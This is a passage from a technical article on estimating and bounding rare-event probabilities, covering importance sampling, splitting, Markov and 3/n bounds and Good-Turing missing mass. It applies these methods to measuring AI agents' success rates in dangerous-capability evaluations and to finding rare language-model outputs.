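Starting from the first success, the evaluator can generate more typical ones. In the normal example, the evaluator replaces one of the 100 draws with a new one from the original distribution, keeps the change only if the attempt still succeeds, and repeats this many times. The resulting successes have a weight of about 0.15, in line with the earlier rough calculation. In a sample of 1,000 attempts centred on 1, the largest weight is typically about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is ten million times smaller, so the sample contains nothing like a typical success.

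Combining successes generated this way with a conservative lower bound on p also gives an estimate of L without the ln(n) ceiling that limits estimates from the original sample.

A heavy known success does not by itself prove that the estimate is too low, as the negligible left-hand target showed. The evaluator also needs a rough idea of how often the original process succeeds in this way. The check is also limited because small changes to a known success may never lead to a different route.

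### Comparing with plain counting on an easier task

The evaluator can check a rare-event method against plain counting, which has no weights or importance function to choose badly. Plain counting is too slow for the real problem, so the evaluator makes success more likely, for example by lowering the final level, and then runs both methods on the easier problem. If p rises to 0.001, 100,000 plain attempts give about 100 successes and a relative error of about 10%. If the two estimates clearly disagree, the cause is a programming fault or a poor choice of importance function.

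Agreement on the easier version is less informative, because the importance of each route can change with difficulty. Suppose that in the easier version of the two-route task, an attempt that has reached level 1 on route A succeeds with probability 0.01 instead of 0.0001, while route B is unchanged. Route A then contributes 0.001 and route B only 0.00005. Splitting will usually miss route B and give about 0.001, and 100,000 plain attempts would be too few to distinguish this from the true 0.00105. In the original task, missing route B leaves out 83% of p.

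Recording which route each plain success used would help, since about 5 of the 105 expected successes would use route B. The evaluator could then repeat the comparison at several difficulty levels to see whether route B's share grows as the task gets harder.

### The checks compared

| Check | What a failure shows | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error or ESS | A few heavy weights dominate, or there are too few successes | Heavier successes may be missing |
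| Running average | A jump reveals a kind of success the sample had missed | A flat line may last until the first such success |
| Repeated evaluations | The estimate varies too much | All of them may have missed the same route |
| Largest weight share | The estimate depends on very few attempts | Unseen successes may be far heavier than any in the sample |
| Pareto k̂ | The standard error, or even the mean, is unreliable | The tail of an unseen route may be different |
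| R̂ | The chains disagree | All the chains may have missed the same region |
| Different importance functions | At least one set of evaluations is too small or faulty | They may share a blind spot, or the intervals may be too wide |
| Known successes | The sample contains nothing like a typical success | Other routes may be unknown |
| Plain counting on an easier task | The program or importance function is faulty | A minor route may dominate the harder task |

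### Why the sample alone is not enough

Suppose that none of the n attempts entered some region B, which contains successful paths. A second process is identical except that every path in B fails, so its p is smaller by B's contribution. With the same random numbers, both processes would have produced the same sample, so any test computed from that sample gives the same result for both. A test that correctly passes the estimate for the second process will therefore also pass the same estimate for the first, where it is too low.

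If each attempt enters B with probability b, the chance that all n miss it is (1 − b)ⁿ, so a large sample with no entries is good evidence that b is small. In plain counting every weight is 1, so B can contribute no more than b to p. When attempts are weighted or copied, B's contribution is b times the average weight of the attempts that enter it, counting failures as zero. A sample that missed B contains none of those weights, so any limit on B's contribution has to come from knowledge of the process. In the example with a million outcomes, b is one in a million, but the missing outcome supplies half of the true value.

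## Turning the results into an upper bound

Without further assumptions, an unbiased estimator that is never negative gives a lower bound on p, but not the upper bound needed to claim that an event is rare. An upper bound depends on how much probability the sample could have missed.

### A lower bound from any unbiased estimate

By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of evaluations return 20p or more, so p is above a twentieth of the estimate in at least 95% of them. In general,

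p ≥ α × estimate, with confidence 1 − α

where the confidence is the share of evaluations in which the statement is true. In the two-route example, the typical estimate of 0.00001 gives a lower bound of 0.0000005. An evaluation with one arrival by route B gives an estimate 17 times too high, but its lower bound of about 0.00005 is still correct. The bound fails only if two or more starting attempts arrive by route B, which happens in about 0.1% of evaluations.

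Multiplying the estimate by a fixed factor doesn't give a reliable upper bound. However large the factor is, an unbiased estimate can be too low by more than that in nearly every evaluation.

Computer scientists use the lower bound on purpose. *From Sampling to Model Counting* (Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007) describes SampleCount, a program for counting the solutions of a logical formula, which are the ways of setting its variables to true or false that make the formula true. SampleCount sets one variable by a fair coin flip, simplifies the formula, and repeats until an exact counter can handle what is left. It then doubles the exact count once for each flip. If two thirds of M solutions have the first variable true, one flip gives either 2 × 2M/3 or 2 × M/3, which average to M.

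SampleCount divides the result of each of t runs by a safety factor, 2ᵃ, and reports the smallest. The reported bound is too high only if every run is too high, which happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵃᵗ. Gomes and colleagues set a × t to 7, which gives 99% confidence. The program also samples solutions to decide which variable to set next. The guarantee holds even if those samples are bad, because a poor choice of variable only lowers the bound. For one circuit formula with nearly 9,000 variables, the program took about half an hour to find a lower bound of 10¹³³⁹ solutions, while exact counters had not found a single solution after 12 hours.

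Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter (2012), in *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality*, apply the same idea to importance sampling. They note that bounds based on the Chebyshev and Hoeffding inequalities need a number of samples proportional to 1/p, while Markov's inequality works with a single sample. Several independent evaluations can tighten the bound. With five, an evaluator can divide the smallest estimate by 1.82, instead of dividing a single estimate by 20, and keep 95% confidence, because 1.82⁵ is about 20. In the two-route example, this typically raises the lower bound from 0.0000005 to about 0.000003. But if the estimates vary widely, the smallest may be so low that the bound gets worse.

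### An upper bound from an exact sample of successes

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, found a way to get an upper bound in a related problem, estimating the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that a statistical model gives to a set of data, averaged over the possible values of the model's parameters. Bidirectional Monte Carlo runs an unbiased estimator of this probability forwards to get a lower bound and in reverse to get an upper bound. The reverse run starts from an exact sample of the posterior, which is the distribution of the parameters given the data, and produces an unbiased estimate of the reciprocal of the marginal likelihood. By Markov's inequality, that estimate is rarely far too high, so its reciprocal, which estimates the marginal likelihood, is rarely far too low.

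The same argument applies to a rare event. Let q be the chance that an attempt under the changed process Q succeeds. Draw one success from F, the distribution of successes under the original process, and calculate its weight w. If the original process can produce every success that Q can, then

average of 1/w = sum over successes of P(x)/p × Q(x)/P(x) = q/p

By Markov's inequality, 1/w reaches 20q/p at most 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, therefore,

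p ≤ 20 × q × w

In the earlier normal example, an attempt succeeds if the mean of 100 draws exceeds 0.5. If the changed process is centred on 0.5, q is 0.5, and a single success with a mean of 0.52 has a weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. This gives an upper bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times the true value. If the changed process is centred on 1 instead, the same success has a weight of 0.14 and the bound is 2.7, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

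Grosse and colleagues warn that the simplest reverse estimator can be extremely poor in this way even with exact samples, so they move between the two distributions in many small steps. They treat the answer as known for practical purposes once the forward and reverse results agree to within a factor of about 2.7.

The successes have to be an exact sample because an upper bound must cover every route to success, including any that nobody has found. Draws from F include every route in its true proportion, so in the two-route example 83% of them come from route B. An evaluation that missed route B can supply only successes by route A, so the formula bounds only the chance of succeeding by route A. Grosse and colleagues make the same point about approximate posterior samples, which can produce an "upper bound" below the true value if the sampler missed an important region.

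They get their exact sample by choosing parameters at random and generating simulated data from them, which makes those parameters an exact draw from the posterior for that data. They know of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data. For a rare event, the equivalent of an exact sample is a success that the original process produces unaided. At p = 0.00006, getting one takes about 17,000 attempts on average, and counting the successes in that many attempts already gives an upper bound. Making small changes to a known success, as in the previous section, is no substitute because the changes may never lead to another route to success.

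### Plain counting when every attempt fails

If the true probability is u, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small clinical trials in which no patient has the adverse event of interest. The 3 is ln 20, rounded up slightly. Certifying that p is below 0.00006 therefore takes about 50,000 attempts, all of which must fail. The calculation doesn't require a list of routes, because each attempt is an independent run of the original process, with the same chance of taking each route.

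A process that is only slightly safer than the limit will usually fail this test. If p is 0.00003, half the limit, 50,000 attempts produce no successes only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, p has to be about 0.000002, nearly 30 times below the limit. An evaluator can plan to allow one success, which raises the required number of attempts to about 79,000. The evaluator has to decide this before the first attempt, because adding attempts after seeing a success changes the error rate.

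The bound should not be read as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators want companies to use the 3/n rule to assign a frequency to a side effect not seen in trials. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. If none of the 500 patients in a trial has the side effect, the rule gives a limit of 0.6%, whether the true rate is 0.5% or zero.

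### An allowance for unseen routes

The next bound, for splitting, is a derivation from the 3/n rule and not a published theorem. In the two-route example, suppose that none of the 500 starting attempts reached level 1 by route B. The successes by route A give an upper limit of about 0.000017 for that route. To this the evaluator has to add an allowance for routes that no attempt took:

allowance = (largest plausible chance of reaching level 1 by such a route) × (largest possible chance of success from there)

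The starting attempts are ordinary runs of the process until they reach level 1, so the 3/n rule applies to the first factor and limits it to 3/500, or 0.006. Nothing in the sample limits the second factor, which could be as high as 1. The bound is then

p ≤ 0.000017 + 0.006 × 1 ≈ 0.006

This bound is 600 times the estimate and 100 times the true value. It rises to about 0.007 if both limits must hold together with 95% confidence. Five hundred plain attempts with no successes would also have given 0.006, so the 100,000 copies made at level 1 have not improved the upper bound.

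A cleverer calculation from the same data could not do much better. A second process could give each starting attempt a 0.002 chance of entering a hidden route that always succeeds, and otherwise be identical to the first. In 37% of evaluations of the second process, none of the 500 starting attempts enters the hidden route, and the data look like data from the first process. The second process succeeds with probability at least 0.002, so a valid 95% bound can fall below 0.002 in at most 5% of its evaluations. The bound can therefore fall below 0.002 in at most 0.05/0.37, or about 14%, of evaluations of the first process.

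The allowance can be smaller if the evaluator knows the route. Suppose an expert points out a third route, and the evaluator runs 3,000 attempts from level 1 on that route, all of which fail. With each limit at 97.5% confidence, the chance of reaching level 1 by this route is at most 0.0074, and the chance of success from there is at most 0.0012. The allowance for the route is their product, about 0.000009. Plain counting over all 3,500 attempts would have given a much higher limit, about 0.0009. The same test on route B would not reduce the allowance much, because about half of the attempts would succeed, but the evaluator would learn which route to study next.

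### Why the routes must be fixed beforehand

The 3/n rule applies only to a class of routes that the evaluator defined before looking at the sample. Suppose attempts can reach level 1 by a million equally likely routes, and after 500 attempts the evaluator puts all the unused routes into one class. No attempt entered that class, so the rule would put its probability at no more than 0.6%, but its actual probability is more than 99.9%.

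Fixing several classes in advance doesn't loosen the bound much. Ten classes can form 1,024 different groups, any of which could be the group that no attempt entered. Giving each group an equal share of the 5% error changes the 3 in the rule to ln(20 × 1,024), or 9.9. After 500 attempts, the classes with no entries then have a total probability of at most 0.02. One of the ten classes should be "any other way of reaching level 1", since otherwise the bound leaves out every route that nobody thought of. The chance of success from that class is unknown, so it has to be set at 1.

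If the evaluator cannot list the classes, the relevant quantity is the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything that did not appear in the sample. The standard estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma cipher, is the share of the sample made up of items that occurred exactly once. With a million equally likely paths, nearly all of 500 attempts take a path that no other attempt took, so the estimate is correctly close to 100%.

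McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, turned this estimate into an upper bound. With confidence 1 − δ and n observations,

missing mass ≤ (share of items seen once) + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 500 attempts and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.41. Even if every route in the sample appeared many times, the upper bound on the total probability of unseen routes would be 41%, compared with 0.6% for a single class fixed beforehand. Reducing the added term to 0.006 would take about 2.4 million attempts.

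*On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) improves the constants by proving that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more with probability at most exp(−nε²). Combining this with the other steps in McAllester and Schapire's proof gives an added term of about 0.21 for 500 attempts, which is still 35 times the limit for one fixed class. A route that appears in the sample can also be badly underrepresented. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) addresses this by bounding the *underestimated mass*, the total probability of classes whose share of the sample is at most a quarter of their true probability.

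### Assumptions that recover the gain

Splitting can give a much lower upper bound if the evaluator assumes that every attempt at level 1 has the same chance of success, however it got there. In the two-route example, 50 of the 500 starting attempts reached level 1, so the upper bound on the chance of reaching it is about 0.13. From there, 10 of 100,000 copies succeeded, so the upper bound on the chance of success is about 0.00018. The product is 0.000024, only 2.4 times the estimate. But this bound is below the true value of 0.00006, because the assumption is false for route B.

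Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such a bound requires when an AI agent attempts a multi-step task. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, prepares a starting state for each, and runs the agent several times from every state. If all the runs fail, the result is a "clean sheet". The question is then how high the agent's chance of completing the whole task could still be, given a budget of B *milestone attempts*, each a single try at one milestone.

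Their bound holds under three conditions:

1. The agent has to pass every milestone in order, with no way to skip one and no other route to the goal. A failure erases as much progress as the model assumes.
2. Every milestone attempt uses up one unit of the budget.
3. After every possible history, the next milestone attempt succeeds with at most the probability that it has in the evaluation.

The history in the third condition includes the agent's memory and anything its users have told it. The agent can adapt, take advice or change its plan, as long as its chance of reaching the next milestone stays at or below the cap.

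If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, completing a task with k milestones takes k successes in a row. Such a run can start at B − k + 1 different points in the budget, and each has a probability of at most the product of the milestone probabilities. Adding these up gives

chance of completing the task ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If the agent instead keeps all its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B milestone attempts, so the multiplier is the number of ways to choose k attempts from B. With four milestones and a budget of 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 in the first case and about 3.9 million in this one.

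### Four milestones with ten failures each

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to published results in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at all four milestones of a task. They ask what budget keeps the chance of completing the task below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

Forty failures rule out milestone probabilities that would produce such a record less than 2.5% of the time. Among the combinations that remain, the product is largest when all four probabilities are equal:

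(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 1/40, which gives p = 0.088 and p⁴ = 0.00006

Plain counting needs about 50,000 attempts to establish the same limit at 95% confidence, or 61,000 at 97.5%. Here 40 milestone attempts are enough only because of the three conditions.

If the agent loses all its progress after each failure, its chance of completion with a budget of B is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% up to a budget of 169. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and an exact calculation shows that its chance stays below 1% only up to a budget of 10.

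| Effect of a failure | Unit of the budget | Largest budget for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erases all progress | Milestone attempts | 169, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
| Erases all progress | Complete attempts at the task | 166 |
| Erases nothing | Milestone attempts | 10 |

Using the wrong row would be a serious mistake, because an agent that passes each milestone with probability 0.088 and keeps its progress would complete the task within 169 milestone attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

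The difference grows with the budget. For four milestones, the number of failures the evaluator needs to see, without any successes, grows roughly with the fourth root of the budget under a complete reset, but in direct proportion to the budget if the agent keeps its progress. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million milestone attempts, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures in the first case and 16 million in the second. Tasks with checkpoints that save some progress fall in between.

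As with classes of routes, the evaluator has to fix the number of runs per milestone in advance. If any run succeeds, this procedure gives no bound, and a rule that allowed successes would need its own calculation.

### When average success rates are not enough

The third condition caps the chance of success after every history, which is much stronger than capping the average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show the difference with a task that has two milestones, a budget of two milestone attempts and an agent that keeps its progress. A hidden factor, fixed at the start of each use of the agent, is favourable with probability r. Every milestone attempt succeeds if the factor is favourable and fails otherwise. An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh runs measures a success rate of r for both. Multiplying the two rates gives r², but the agent completes the task with probability r.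 If r is 0.01, the estimate is a hundred times too low.

The same thing could happen with the four-milestone record. Suppose a hidden factor of this kind is favourable with probability 0.088. Forty independent runs would still all fail 2.5% of the time, so the record cannot exclude this value at 97.5% confidence. The agent would then complete the task in its first four milestone attempts with probability 0.088, not 0.00006. Forty plain attempts with no successes give the same limit of 0.088, so testing the milestones separately gives no advantage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say this is generally true when outcomes at different milestones may depend on one another in any way.

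In the two-route example, the hidden factor is the route. A cap based on the average attempt at level 1, or on a prepared state from route A, is far too low for an attempt that arrived by route B.

Applying the bound to a deployed agent also requires assuming that its chance of success in every state it reaches by itself is no higher than the success rates measured from prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and say that the evaluation does not test it. It can fail if the prepared states differ from the ones the agent would reach, if attempts share a hidden cause, or if the agent improves from one attempt to the next. More runs from the same prepared states would lower the calculated bound but would not make any of these failures less likely.

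## Estimating success rates of AI agents on tasks they almost always fail

Researchers compared estimates of AI agents' success rates with the measured rates and found that most of the estimates were too low. This was usually because the estimation methods were wrong on average, an error that more attempts do not correct. Skew was rarely the main reason.

### The methods of Phuong and colleagues

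Phuong and colleagues (2024), a team at Google DeepMind, tested language-model agents for dangerous abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a post by a group that examined their work, describes four methods that they used in order, moving on whenever one gave no estimate:

1. Run the whole task several times and count the successes.
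2. If every run fails, divide the task into milestones. For each milestone, start the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measure how often it passes, and multiply the rates. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions for the earlier part.
3. Where the agent never passes a milestone, let a human expert choose among its possible actions, and correct for the help.
4. If that fails too, take a complete human-written solution and calculate the probability that the model would produce exactly those actions.

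The last method gives only a lower bound, because it counts only one of many ways to succeed. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the estimate is about 10⁻²³, even if the agent nearly always succeeds with differently worded solutions.

The milestone method reduces scatter. In the post's example, an agent passes each of a task's two milestones with probability 1/20, so p is 1/400. With 100 runs of the whole task, plain counting returns zero in 78% of evaluations. With 100 runs at each milestone, which take about the same total effort, the variance is about 9.5 times smaller. By direct calculation, the typical estimate is then 0.0021, compared with the true 0.0025, and 58% of evaluations are too low. The remaining skew is therefore mild, provided that the agent has to pass both milestones in order and cannot succeed any other way.

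### A test on ten tasks

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the second and third methods on tasks that agents solve often enough to estimate the success rate by counting successes. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for four. The tasks involved running code, searching folders and solving logic or arithmetic problems, and each had two to eight milestones. For each task, the team ran the agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. Each run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

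The complete runs were graded in two ways. Strict grading required the correct value at every milestone, in order, while final-answer grading required only a correct end result.

| Task | Final answer correct | All milestones in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
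| Fibonacci number | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Food sales table | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates agreed well with the measured rates, and only one measured rate fell outside its 97.5% interval. Under final-answer grading, all ten estimates were too low, and seven measured rates were above their intervals. The median estimate was about three quarters of the measured rate.

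The gap comes from successful runs that did not follow the milestones. In the scavenger hunt, 79 of 100 runs ended with the correct answer, but only 46 submitted every intermediate value in order. The milestone method counts the other 33 as failures, so the estimate would still leave out such runs even with more data. Skew cannot explain a gap of that size, because with 100 runs per milestone and pass rates like these, the typical estimate should be only about 1% below the average.

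The post gives several examples of such routes. In one task, a subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess correctly one time in 12. In another, the evaluators expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. One task from Phuong and colleagues required the agent to sign up for an online service and then install software, although it could have done these in either order. Their task of setting up a Bitcoin wallet fits the method much better, because the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and it is hard to think of another order.

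Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the milestone method, with each step depending on the one before. They expect estimates to fall further short on realistic work such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent could reasonably start with any of several bugs. Their experiment does not measure this, and it provides little evidence about rare successes because the agents solved nine of the ten tasks at least a quarter of the time.

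### The one task with rare successes

The exception was the task of modifying and rerunning a program. Under strict grading, one of 100 complete runs succeeded, while the milestone estimate was 0.1%. The post calls this a significant outlier, because even the 99.99% interval around the estimate excluded the measured rate of 1%. But with only one success in 100 runs, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, and an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. The evidence that the estimate was too low is much stronger under final-answer grading, where three runs succeeded. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least three times in 100 runs only about 0.015% of the time.

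According to the post, the estimate was low because only seven runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the 100 runs at the second milestone had to continue from those seven. When the team started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. Both estimates are within the interval for the true strict rate, so this task cannot show which starting point was better.

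The two starting points do differ in theory. Continuing from the agent's own successful runs is a form of splitting, so under strict grading the estimate is unbiased apart from a small effect of the Bayesian formula the team used. The estimate can still be skewed, and seven ancestors are very few. With a human-written starting point, the estimate may also be biased. The human's work may be cleaner than anything the agent would produce, which makes the estimate too high, or so unlike the agent's own work that the agent continues it badly, which makes the estimate too low. The team saw errors in both directions in early experiments.

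The team ran the milestone method once per task, which can show whether its estimates are wrong on average across many tasks, but not how the estimates for a single task are distributed. Observing skew directly would require repeating the whole evaluation many times on a task with a known, very low success rate.

### Expert best-of-N

For this method, the evaluator samples N possible actions each time the agent has to act and sorts them by the probability that the model gives them. An expert goes down the list and selects the first action that seems likely to make progress. If the selected actions were at positions i₁, i₂, …, iₖ, the estimate is

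1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

Each step multiplies the estimate by 1/2 if the expert takes the first action, 1/6 if the second and 1/12 if the third. The formula treats the expert's choice as information given to the agent, and reduces the estimate more for choices further down the list.

Højmark and colleagues point out that this is importance sampling with the wrong weights. The factor for each step should correct for how much the expert changed the process. If nearly every action makes progress, the expert changes almost nothing and the factor should be close to 1, but in the formula it is never more than 1/2.

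In the doubling task, the agent has to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on. It succeeds in 96% of runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. The formula gives that result when the first action is chosen at each of eight steps, since 1/2⁸ is 0.0039. The hardest of the ten tasks had a higher estimate, 0.8%. All ten estimates were too low, even though the team left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, which can only have raised the averages. The figures are rough because there were only three runs per task, but sampling error cannot account for gaps this large.

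The formula also gives skewed estimates at difficult steps. Suppose the agent's possible actions form a long list in random order, and a fraction *a* of them would make progress. The correct factor for the step is then *a*.

| Share of actions that make progress | Average factor from the formula | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.31 | between 0.17 and 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.083 | 0.018 |

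At a difficult step, where 10% of actions work, the average factor is nearly right. But the expert typically has to go down to the seventh action to find one that works, which gives a factor of 1/56, less than a fifth of the correct 10%. More than half of the average comes from the one case in ten in which the first action works. A long task also has many easy steps, and at those even the average factor is wrong.

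Correcting the estimates afterwards would not fix the method. Højmark and colleagues consider adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task. Each added step halves the estimate but barely changes the real success rate. After enough of them, the easy task has the same estimate as a hard one, so no correction based only on the estimate can be right for both.

The post proposes a replacement, the *Expert Completion Ratio*. At each step, the expert takes the share of sampled actions that make progress as the step's success rate, then continues from the best action. This removes the automatic penalty for easy steps. On the same ten tasks, the estimates were much closer to the measured rates but still below the final-answer rate in eight cases. For the freon task, the estimate was 24% and the measured rate was 91%. The method assumes that an agent never recovers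 from an action the expert rejects, which biases the estimate downward, but it also measures every later step from the best available position, which biases the estimate upward.

Højmark and colleagues recommend that future work use methods from the rare-event literature, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which comes from molecular simulation and is related to splitting. These methods would correct the average estimate, but the distribution of estimates could still be skewed.

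### When one success makes the next more likely

The previous section showed that multiplying rates from fresh runs gives an estimate that is far too low when a hidden factor decides every outcome. The error can also be large when the steps are less strongly linked.

Suppose that in 1% of runs an agent finds the right documentation at the start and then passes each of two steps with probability 0.5. In the other 99%, it passes each step with probability 0.01. The measured rate for either step in fresh runs is

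0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149

and the product of the two rates is 0.00022. The actual chance of passing both is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0026

which is about 12 times higher. With four such steps, the product is too low by a factor of nearly 13,000.

Starting the second step from runs in which the agent passed the first corrects the average. In about a third of those runs, the agent has found the documentation, so the success rate at the second step rises to 0.174, and the estimated chance of passing both steps is 0.0149 × 0.174, or about 0.0026. The saved run has to include whatever raised the second rate. If the evaluator restores the files but not the text in the agent's memory, that rate falls back to 0.0149.

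Even when estimates average out to the true success rate, the typical estimate may still be too low, as in the two-route example. An evaluation with 100 starting runs has an average of 0.5 runs that find the documentation and pass the first step, and 61% of evaluations have none.

Success at one step can also make success at the next less likely. For example, a hasty fix may pass the first milestone but leave code that makes the second harder. Multiplying the success rates measured from clean, prepared states then overestimates the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

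### Step rates in long coding tasks

Benchmarks with many dependent steps might seem to test this. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps with a budget of two to four hours per step. Each step starts from the code the agent wrote in the previous steps. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step of a task in 18.5% of its attempts. The chains average 8.3 steps, so an evaluator could raise the share of all steps that the model passed to the power 8.3 and compare the result with 18.5%.

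If an agent completes multi-step tasks more often than its average step success rate predicts, that does not show that success at one step helps with the next, because the average mixes easy and hard tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, an average of 35%. If those were the success rates for each step in eight-step tasks, and the steps within each task were independent, the agent would complete about 4.2% of tasks, nearly all of them easy ones. Raising the average step rate to the eighth power gives 0.02%, almost 200 times lower.

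The results of Zeng and colleagues show that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If the best model had an 18.5% chance on every task, it would solve 56% of them at least once in four attempts, but it solved only 31.9%. Their grading creates another problem because it scores every step even when an earlier one has failed, whereas the milestone method needs each step's success rate after all earlier steps have passed.

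The benchmark has a reference solution for every step, so an evaluator could run a fair test by starting the agent from each of these solutions and multiplying the resulting success rates. The evaluator would then compare this product, separately for each task, with the share of runs in which the agent completes every step working from its own code.

### Tasks with no success in a few attempts

In the same benchmark, the best model failed all four attempts at 47 of the 69 tasks. The other eight models together solved nine of those 47, so those nine were not broken or impossible. The best model might still never have solved them, because the other models may have had abilities it lacked.

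Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran one small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks every time and never solved 83. Eight failures on any one of these 83 tasks are weak evidence that the agent cannot solve it. An agent with a 5% chance of success would fail all eight attempts 66% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate after eight failures is 31%.

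Pooling the 664 failed attempts on the 83 tasks gives a much lower upper bound, but the bound is invalid because the evaluator selected these tasks after seeing that they had no successes. The 3/n rule would put their average success rate below 0.5%. If the agent had a 5% chance on each of the 128 tasks, about 85 of them would have no success in eight attempts, and the same calculation would again give a bound of about 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. The real tasks were not all alike, since the agent solved 10 of them every time, but the example shows how large the error can be. A valid bound for the 83 tasks would require new attempts by the same agent. If its chance on each were 1%, another eight attempts per task would produce about seven successes in 664.

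Using a different version of the agent for the new attempts would make a success harder to interpret, since it could come from the change or from chance. Nguyen also tested six configurations of an agent with a larger model on 70 tasks. Each configuration solved between 37 and 44, and statistical tests detected no difference between any two. But 25 tasks were solved by some configurations and not others. Failure under one configuration is therefore a poor predictor of the result under another, whether the difference comes from the configuration or from chance.

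The amount of computation an agent may use matters in a similar way. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the usual limits changes agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Højmark and colleagues counted any run that reached 30 messages without a solution as a failure. An estimate made under such a limit can be right for the limited agent but too low for an agent with a larger budget.

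### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have tested estimators on much smaller probabilities for single outputs, where an attempt takes a fraction of a second. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three very small language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a model would rank a particular token first on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of Python code. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The measured values are rough at the low end, since 4.3 billion inputs produce about four successes when p is 10⁻⁹, a relative error of almost 50%.

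Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that lead to the token. The other two, called *activation extrapolation* methods, don't need to find such an input. For example, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) records the model's internal state for many random inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 recorded states give over four billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

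Importance sampling did better overall than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain counting. These rankings don't show whether the raw estimates were too high or too low, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them. Many of the methods often returned zero, for which the error measure is undefined, so they passed all estimates through a curve fitted to the measured probabilities. Such a curve can correct for estimates that are consistently too low. An evaluator with a real problem could not fit the curve, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

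Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using an error measure that accepts estimates of zero. They report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no successful input, while QLD mainly overestimates rare events. An unbiased method can still return such zeros if its estimates are extremely skewed. The overestimates come from QLD's false assumption of independence, so more samples would not remove them.

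They also applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the model's internal states, scoring each state by how close it comes to producing the target token. Their method draws the states from a fitted distribution instead of the real one, so its estimates are correct on average only to the extent that the two distributions match. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as biased for the two-layer model.

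The top-ranked method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 points and one ten times too high by 1.4. QLD could beat splitting under penalties like these because it tended to overestimate, but splitting often did better under symmetric penalties. Parulekar and Liu also compare how much the errors vary from token to token, which differs from how much repeated evaluations of a single token would vary.

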